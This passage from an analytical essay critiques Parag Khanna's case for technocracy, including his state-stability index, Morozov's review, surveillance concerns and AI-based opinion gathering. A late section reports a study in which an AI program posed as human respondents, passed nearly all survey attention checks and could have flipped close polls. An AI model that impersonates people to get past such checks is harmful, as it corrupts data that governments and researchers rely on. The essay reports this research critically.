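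At the Council on Foreign Relations, Khanna replied differently, saying that success depended on will, competence and vision rather than a state's size, and that the United States had shown all of these in earlier generations. But earlier in the same talk he had said that in smaller states somebody can propose a good idea in the morning and see it implemented by dinner, which was "not the situation here". An American president has to deal with Congress, fifty states and the courts, however competent the officials are.

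Daljit Singh, a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, reviewed Khanna's book *The Future Is Asian* (2019) for Fulcrum in *A Cheery Optimism About Asia’s Rise and Its Future*. He agrees with Khanna that other Asian countries can learn from Singapore, and many have tried to. But he doubts that they will get the same results, because Singapore was unusually lucky in the ability and honesty of its founders, and because reform is easier there than in Indonesia or India. The luck is a particular problem for Khanna's case because other countries cannot copy it.

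### The Periodic Table of States

Khanna's most systematic attempt to compare countries is an index he published through his company AlphaGeo and introduced in *The Periodic Table of States* in Foreign Policy. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he was tired of rankings in which big countries always win on power and small European ones on governance. He also thought credit ratings were too narrow a guide to whether a state is sound.

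The index combines 26 variables in two groups. "Strength" includes population, territory, military capability, industry and currency stability. "Stateness", or how well a state functions, covers the rule of law, the bureaucracy, public services, income, food security and adaptation to climate change. According to AlphaGeo's description of the method, reproduced in Living Geography's *AlphaGeo* (2025), each measure of strength becomes a percentile score, and all of them count equally. Khanna adds strength to stateness and calls the total "stability". Switzerland came first, Germany second and the United States sixth.

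Because the two scores are added, power can make up for poor government. A large country that gets 95 for strength and 65 for stateness would beat a small one that gets 60 and 95, by 160 to 155, although the small one is much better run. Khanna acknowledged that the United States holds sixth place because of its strength score, and that it does poorly against its peers on inequality and public services. Size probably also helps explain why Iceland, with fewer than 400,000 people, came 50th and Saudi Arabia 24th.

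The results do not favour autocracy. *How do you rank countries?* (Bardsley, 2025), in The National, lists the top ten as Switzerland, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, Canada, the United States, France, Denmark and the United Kingdom. All ten are democracies, and China was 13th. Khanna told finews.asia that Singapore was also in the top ten, but it is not on Bardsley's list.

The index also cannot show that technocracy works, because Khanna counts an effective bureaucracy and efficient public services as parts of stateness, so a country with good administrators scores well by definition. Khanna told Bardsley that the index puts "decidedly less" emphasis on democracy than others do, though it does not leave democracy out. It includes the World Bank's governance indicators, one of which is voice and accountability, and Khanna said that a lower American score on that measure would reduce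 the country's total. The effect might be tiny, because if the World Bank's six dimensions together make up one of 26 equal variables, voice and accountability would account for less than 1 per cent of the total.

"Stability" is also a misleading name for the total. The World Bank's *Political Stability (PV)* defines stability as how secure a government is from violent or unconstitutional challenge. Khanna instead measures things he expects to make a state stable. To test that expectation, he would need to check whether countries with high scores later have fewer coups, defaults or civil wars. He cannot do so yet, because some of the data are so new that he treats 2024 as year one.

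Other rankings show how much the results depend on the choice of indicators. NextShark's *New study ranks Singapore as best state in the world* describes a 2022 index by researchers at the University of Würzburg that also measures "stateness". It placed Singapore first and the United States 22 places lower, whereas Khanna's index has the United States ahead of Singapore. The Elite Quality Index, which measures whether a country's elites create value or extract it, ranked the United States 16th in 2024. The next year its compilers added five indicators on artificial intelligence, and SMU (2025) reported that this raised the country to second. The economist Frederic Schneider suggested to Bardsley that governments would often do better with several separate indicators than with a single score, because they have different goals.

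### Choosing countries by their success

Even a perfect description of Singapore would not show that technocracy causes prosperity. Studying only successful technocracies makes the system look reliable, just as interviewing only lottery winners makes buying tickets look profitable. To find out whether technocracy helps, one must also look at technocracies that failed and democracies that did well.

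Khanna's own travels suggest that the failures may be numerous. *Asia is where the action is*, an article from Singapore's investment agency, EDB, says he visited 50 countries between 2004 and 2007 and concluded that each of the emerging markets among them wanted its own Lee Kuan Yew. If so many wanted one and so few matched Singapore's results, the model must be very hard to copy. In *Democracy and Development* (2000), Adam Przeworski and colleagues found that average growth between 1950 and 1990 was similar in democracies and dictatorships, but that growth varied much more among dictatorships, so a country that gives up democracy in the hope of becoming Singapore might get a disaster instead.

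*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), a later study by Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson, estimated that a country that becomes democratic is about 20 per cent richer after 25 years than it would otherwise have been. The study covered more than 170 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries often become democratic during an economic slump, which could make a simple comparison of growth before and after misleading, so the four economists took account of each country's income in earlier years and its permanent characteristics. They also ran a separate test based on democracy's tendency to spread through a region in waves, because a country's own economy is a less likely cause of a change that is also happening in its neighbours.

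That result counts against Khanna's claim that China has shown that delivery without democracy is better than democracy at the expense of delivery. It also bears on Singh's suggestion that a strong illiberal state may suit the early stages of development, because the economists found similar benefits in poorer and richer countries. But 20 per cent over 25 years is only about 0.7 per cent a year, much less than the gap between well-run and badly run countries, so Khanna could fairly reply that the quality of government matters more than its type. The economists measured the average effect of becoming a democracy and did not test whether giving civil servants more power would improve an existing democracy.

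Khanna's preferred examples have changed in a way that suits this evidence. Singh complained that *The Future Is Asian* was dismissive of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan because American influence had shaped them after the war. After the pandemic, in an essay for CIRSD, a Serbian policy centre, Khanna called them "gold-standard democracies" and praised their mixture of competence and transparency. Singh notes in a postscript that by 2021 Khanna saw no tension between democracy and technocracy. The three countries are much better evidence for that view than China is. But their voters can remove the politicians to whom the experts answer, so these countries support Khanna's call for a stronger civil service but not his wish to weaken elected politicians.

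## Whether technology and data can do what Khanna expects

Khanna relies on technology as much as on foreign examples. *Hybrid Reality* argues that mastery of technology determines which countries lead the world, and *Technocracy in America* argues that officials can use data to learn, between elections, what citizens want. Morozov attacked the first idea in 2012, and Laniuk and Fichter later attacked the second.

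### Morozov's arguments without the insults

Morozov's review for The New Republic is so rude that its arguments are easy to miss. He first attacks the idea that technology is an autonomous force, with a logic that people can harness but cannot change. He argues that this would mean the United States used Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, simply because it had the better technology. He is right that this is a poor explanation. The worm made a new kind of attack possible, but officials had to want to slow Iran's nuclear programme and to prefer sabotage to bombing.

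The Khannas waver on whether technology itself determines who dominates. In a Washington Post profile, *Parag and Ayesha Khanna foresee a hybrid future, and it’s great*, Schroeder quotes Parag Khanna as saying that the superpowers of the future will not be China or America "but Technology with a big T". Khanna adds that the question is who will use it more quickly and wisely, which makes the outcome depend on people. The couple could safely claim that new technology changes what states can do, but that would not show that it determines who dominates, because governments also decide who gets the technology. Since 2022, for example, the United States has restricted sales of advanced computer chips to China.

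Morozov also denies that a Hybrid Age has begun, because people have always depended on their tools. He quotes the bioethicist Daniel Callahan, who wrote in 1971 that "to be human is to be technological". The Khannas write that humans and technology have moved from coexistence to coevolution, but that happened thousands of years ago. Many adults, for example, can digest milk because their ancestors kept dairy animals. Still, an old relationship can change enough to deserve a new name. Historians find it useful to speak of an Industrial Revolution even though people burned wood long before the steam engine. To justify the new name, the Khannas would have to say what has changed and by how much, and Morozov complains that they mostly write "increasingly" instead.

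His charge that Technik is circular is stronger. The Khannas write that good Technik requires the attributes that deliver human development, economic growth, political inclusiveness and "technology preparedness". The last item repeats the definition, since Technik is supposed to be a society's capacity to master technology. The others are benefits Technik is supposed to bring. If a country has good Technik because it is growing, Technik cannot explain the growth. The Khannas could have avoided this by measuring something separate, such as how quickly adults learn to use an unfamiliar device, and then checking whether countries that did well on it later grew faster.

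The Khannas praise Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, and Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist, for advising Washington on open data. Morozov objects that such advisers are not neutral, since O'Reilly's company might profit from the policy and Newmark is a "cyber-libertarian". He weakens the point by adding that Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia and an adviser to the British government, named his daughter after a character in a novel. An adviser's taste in novels proves little, and O'Reilly's financial interest does not make open data a bad idea. But Khanna's plan depends on experts who seek only the public's welfare, so it needs conflict-of-interest rules as much as any parliament does.

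The argument most damaging to Khanna's politics is that he and other enthusiasts treat political problems as technical ones. One of Morozov's examples is privacy, where people buy tools to hide their identity online instead of campaigning for new laws. Caulfield (2012) made the same point more politely in *True of EdTech as Well*, arguing that if a web browser steals your information, you may do best to switch to another, but society does best to pass a law against it.

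Morozov exaggerates how far the Khannas ignore politics. They told Schroeder that governments should relax visa laws and let cities promote their own trade and investment, which are political reforms. Technology can also make a political problem easier. Cheap solar panels have reduced the cost of slowing climate change, for example. But people still have to decide who should pay, and expertise in solar panels doesn't help them do that.

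Morozov calls the Khannas "eschatological consultants" because they announce a great transition and then offer to guide clients through it. He calls their Hybrid Reality Institute a for-profit firm, while Schroeder calls it a nonprofit. A later Milken Institute speaker biography describes Hybrid Reality as a "boutique geostrategic advisory firm" with Parag Khanna as managing partner. Khanna told finews.asia that he started AlphaGeo to "monetize" his predictions about which places would gain from climate change and migration.

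Khanna's company, AlphaGeo, sells help with the changes he predicts. That doesn't make his forecasts false, and it gives him a reason to be accurate, since investors who lose money will stop paying. But consultants seldom win clients by saying that little is changing, so readers can reasonably ask him for more evidence.

### Criticism of Morozov's method

The science journalist Carl Zimmer shared Morozov's low opinion of TED's e-books but disliked how he attacked them. Zimmer (2012) objected to Morozov's remark that the Human Genome Project had achieved little despite the early hype. He listed accomplishments such as the discovery of a previously unknown lineage of extinct humans in Siberia and of mutations that cause genetic diseases. He thought Morozov belittled whatever the Khannas liked. Morozov replied under the article that he had judged the project against its leaders' promise to transform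 medicine. That is a fair benchmark, but he had not explained it to his readers.

In the article, Zimmer also asked what Morozov thought was the proper place of technology and science in society. Morozov answered that nobody could state one, because the question treats science and society as separate things. Zimmer replied that vaccines had also once inspired great enthusiasm and large promises, and had not been a waste of resources. Morozov may be right about the question, but a critic still needs some way to tell worthwhile technologies, such as vaccines, from plans like the one he mocks in the review, to drop tablet computers from helicopters on poor countries.

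Other writers made similar complaints. Morozov had also reviewed Jeff Jarvis's book *Public Parts*, and Jarvis, in openDemocracy's *Intellectuals against the public sphere*, called the review "more character assassination than discussion of ideas". Joshua Cohen, a friend who published many of Morozov's early essays, was more measured. He wrote in *On Evgeny Morozov* (2014) that the criticism Morozov practises is easier than the constructive work he should do. Cohen added in Columbia Journalism Review's *Evgeny vs. the internet* (2014) that nothing Morozov had written so far could survive the scrutiny he gives to others.

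These complaints are reasons to check Morozov's claims, but he is right that the Khannas' definition of Technik is circular, whether or not he has a better theory. Khanna does not appear to have published a direct reply to the review.

### Data and surveillance

In *Technocracy in America*, Khanna expects data to capture citizens' wishes better than elected representatives do, and to balance those wishes with what is good for people. Data can capture wishes to some extent. A city can learn from ticket sales which buses are crowded, even if no passenger has complained. But data can't supply a rule for balancing wishes with what is good for people. It might show that a tax on sugar would prevent a thousand cases of diabetes and that 60 per cent of citizens oppose it, but not which should count for more.

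Laniuk argues that gathering intelligence about people to control them is surveillance, so the info-state would be "a massive surveillance state". He cites Khanna's advice that governments use social media to learn citizens' priorities. Whether the objection holds depends largely on why the data is gathered, since an anonymous survey about bus routes, for example, would not control anyone. Laniuk does not oppose technology itself, and in the "liberal utopia" he proposes instead, citizens use it to take part in politics. According to Fichter's critique for Swissinfo, Khanna accepts that tracking people and controlling the internet can serve as an excuse for abuse and add nothing to a government's legitimacy.

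But a government can change the purpose once it has the data. During the pandemic, ministers in Singapore, Khanna's model for the info-state, assured the public that officials would use TraceTogether data only for contact tracing. In January 2021 the government admitted that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations. It took a public outcry for parliament to pass a law limiting police use to serious crimes.

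Technology can also work against governments. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, argue that AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, but also helps activists organise and makes corruption harder to hide. Morozov had seen both effects in his twenties, when he trained bloggers and journalists in Eastern Europe. He told Columbia Journalism Review that governments there were more sophisticated than he had expected, and used new types of surveillance and their own bloggers. Laniuk therefore goes too far when he treats a data-driven state as a surveillance state by definition, but Khanna says too little about the courts, journalists and opponents who would have to stop it from becoming one.

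Fichter raises a problem that would remain even if officials were scrupulous. Khanna wants algorithms that adapt as citizens respond, like those that musicians and architects use, and that discriminate against nobody. Fichter replies that such algorithms are utopian, "at least for now". That qualification is too generous, because a better computer cannot show which way of weighting opinions is fair. A program that sums up what the public wants has to weight each opinion, whether by counting everyone equally, giving more weight to people who feel strongly, or favouring those whom a policy will affect most, and these rules can produce different answers.

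### An online debate about immigration

Fichter asks whether Khanna's experts would treat a mostly negative Facebook discussion of immigration as a decision by the people. An example with invented numbers shows why they should not.

Imagine 1,000 citizens, of whom 450 want less immigration and 550 do not. Suppose the first group feels more strongly, so 20 per cent of its members comment online, five times each, while only 6 per cent of the second group comment, twice each.

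| Illustrative figures | Want less immigration | Do not | Share wanting less |
|---|---|---|---|
| All citizens | 450 | 550 | 45% |
| People who comment | 90 | 33 | 73% |
| Comments | 450 | 66 | 87% |
| Voters, if 60% of each group vote | 270 | 330 | 45% |
| Voters, if 70% of the first group and 50% of the second vote | 315 | 275 | 53% |

Officials who counted comments would find overwhelming support for a policy that most citizens reject. They could correct for this by giving more weight to the group that comments less, but they would first need to know how much less it comments, and they could not learn that from the comments alone. On another subject, the comments might understate support instead.

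The last row shows that a vote can also misrepresent the population, but everyone knows the rules of a vote beforehand, each voter counts once, and people who stay at home know they are leaving the decision to others. People who never comment on Facebook have not agreed to leave immigration policy to those who do.

Swiss politicians sometimes have to interpret even a binding vote. In February 2014, 50.3 per cent of Swiss voters approved an initiative to limit immigration with annual quotas. Quotas would have broken an agreement with the European Union on free movement, so in 2016 parliament passed a much milder law. The Swiss People's Party then forced a vote on ending free movement, which voters rejected by a clear majority in 2020. Citizens therefore had a chance to overrule parliament's loose interpretation of the first vote. Khanna's direct technocracy borrows Switzerland's direct votes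 on policies, but he does not make clear whether Americans could use a binding referendum to overrule officials who misread what people write online.

### Using AI to learn what people think

Officials may now be tempted to predict opinions that nobody has expressed. Tianyi Peng and colleagues tested how well AI can do this in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (2025). They gave language models detailed information that a panel of Americans had supplied about themselves, so that each model could imitate one person. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their "digital twins" and compared 164 outcomes.

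The correlation between a person's answers and their twin's averaged only about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Newer models may do better, but an official who relied on these twins would have misread poorer and less educated citizens most often.

Khanna's surveys would question real citizens rather than simulated ones, but AI programs could submit fake answers to them. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI program that fills in online questionnaires while posing as a person. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), he reported that it passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attention checks, the questions researchers use to catch bots and careless respondents. He also calculated that between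 10 and 52 fake answers would have been enough to change the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 presidential election.

Those polls were very close. Few people have much reason to rig an ordinary survey, but they would have a good reason if surveys decided policy. A government could check the identity of everyone who answered, but it might then hold a record of what each citizen thinks. Polling stations avoid this because staff check a voter's name but never see the completed ballot. Khanna's surveys would need a similar way to keep names separate from answers.

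Another experiment, reported in Science in 2024 by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is more encouraging for him. Their AI system read the opinions of small groups of people in Britain and drafted statements that all the members might accept. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their views moved closer together. They also judged for themselves whether the system had understood them. That would be a better form of consultation than having officials study citizens' data and draw their own conclusions.

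Khanna does not appear to have explained in 2025 or 2026 how governments should use AI. At the Council on Foreign Relations he welcomed closer cooperation between Washington and Silicon Valley, including on AI, but as a source of national power. He told finews.asia that he does not use language models to write, because AI "takes away authenticity". A citizen might object for the same reason to a model supplying opinions on their behalf.

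### "Was it right or not right?"

When the moderator at the Council on Foreign Relations mentioned the tough criticism Khanna had received, he replied that he did not live in a world of "he said/she said". He asked instead, "Was it right or not right? Did it play out or not play out?" He said he cared only about predictions, forecasts, arguments and logic.

This is a good standard for a forecast that is specific enough to be proved wrong. But it does not address objections about liberty or accountability, because technocracy could spread exactly as Khanna expects and still be a bad way to govern.

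The Khannas predicted that within a decade people would recognise the importance of China's 12th Five-Year Plan, which covered 2011 to 2015. They chose the right industries. The plan favoured renewable energy and electric cars, and by 2022 China made most of the world's solar panels and electric-car batteries. Morozov responded by joking about how much of the plan's money might reach the Hybrid Reality Institute, and missed the forecast's merits.

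China has since kept to the same course. Ma (2026), in *The Xi Doctrine Zeros in on “High-Quality Development” for China’s Economic Future*, writes that the latest plan cements the shift to an economy driven by innovation. Saich (2026), in *Xi doubles down on state-led growth*, credits the strategy with gains in advanced manufacturing, but adds that it has largely sidelined reforms to raise consumption and address inequality. But the forecast about the 12th plan itself failed. Few people now treat it as a turning point, and the plan that alarmed foreign governments was Made in China 2025, which Beijing announced in 2015.

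The Khannas praised China's "technocrats with term limits" but did not predict that the limits would last. Within six years, China's legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to remove the presidential term limit.

The Khannas also named Argentina, Hungary and Thailand as prime candidates to be replaced by better-designed technocracies. None became one in the following decade. Thailand's army seized power in 2014, Hungarians re-elected the populist Viktor Orbán three times, and in 2023 Argentina elected Javier Milei, an economist who had campaigned on deep cuts to government spending. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 counts against the claim that a "balance of innovation" has replaced the military balance, although cheap drones have helped Ukraine resist a larger army.

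Some of the Khannas' predictions cannot be proven wrong. Ayesha Khanna told Schroeder that oppressive regimes would eventually lose their dominance as individuals took more responsibility, the way they recently had in the Middle East. Egypt's army removed the elected president the next year, but that does not disprove her prediction, because she gave no date for it.

The Khannas' forecast that has held up best is Kurzweil's thesis that machines will surpass human intelligence, which they expected to happen by about 2040. Morozov dismissed the thesis as "ridiculous", but AI has since advanced so quickly that the date now looks reasonable and may prove too late. If machines do surpass people by then, Khanna will have to reconsider *Technocracy in America*, because it assumes that the most competent administrators are human.
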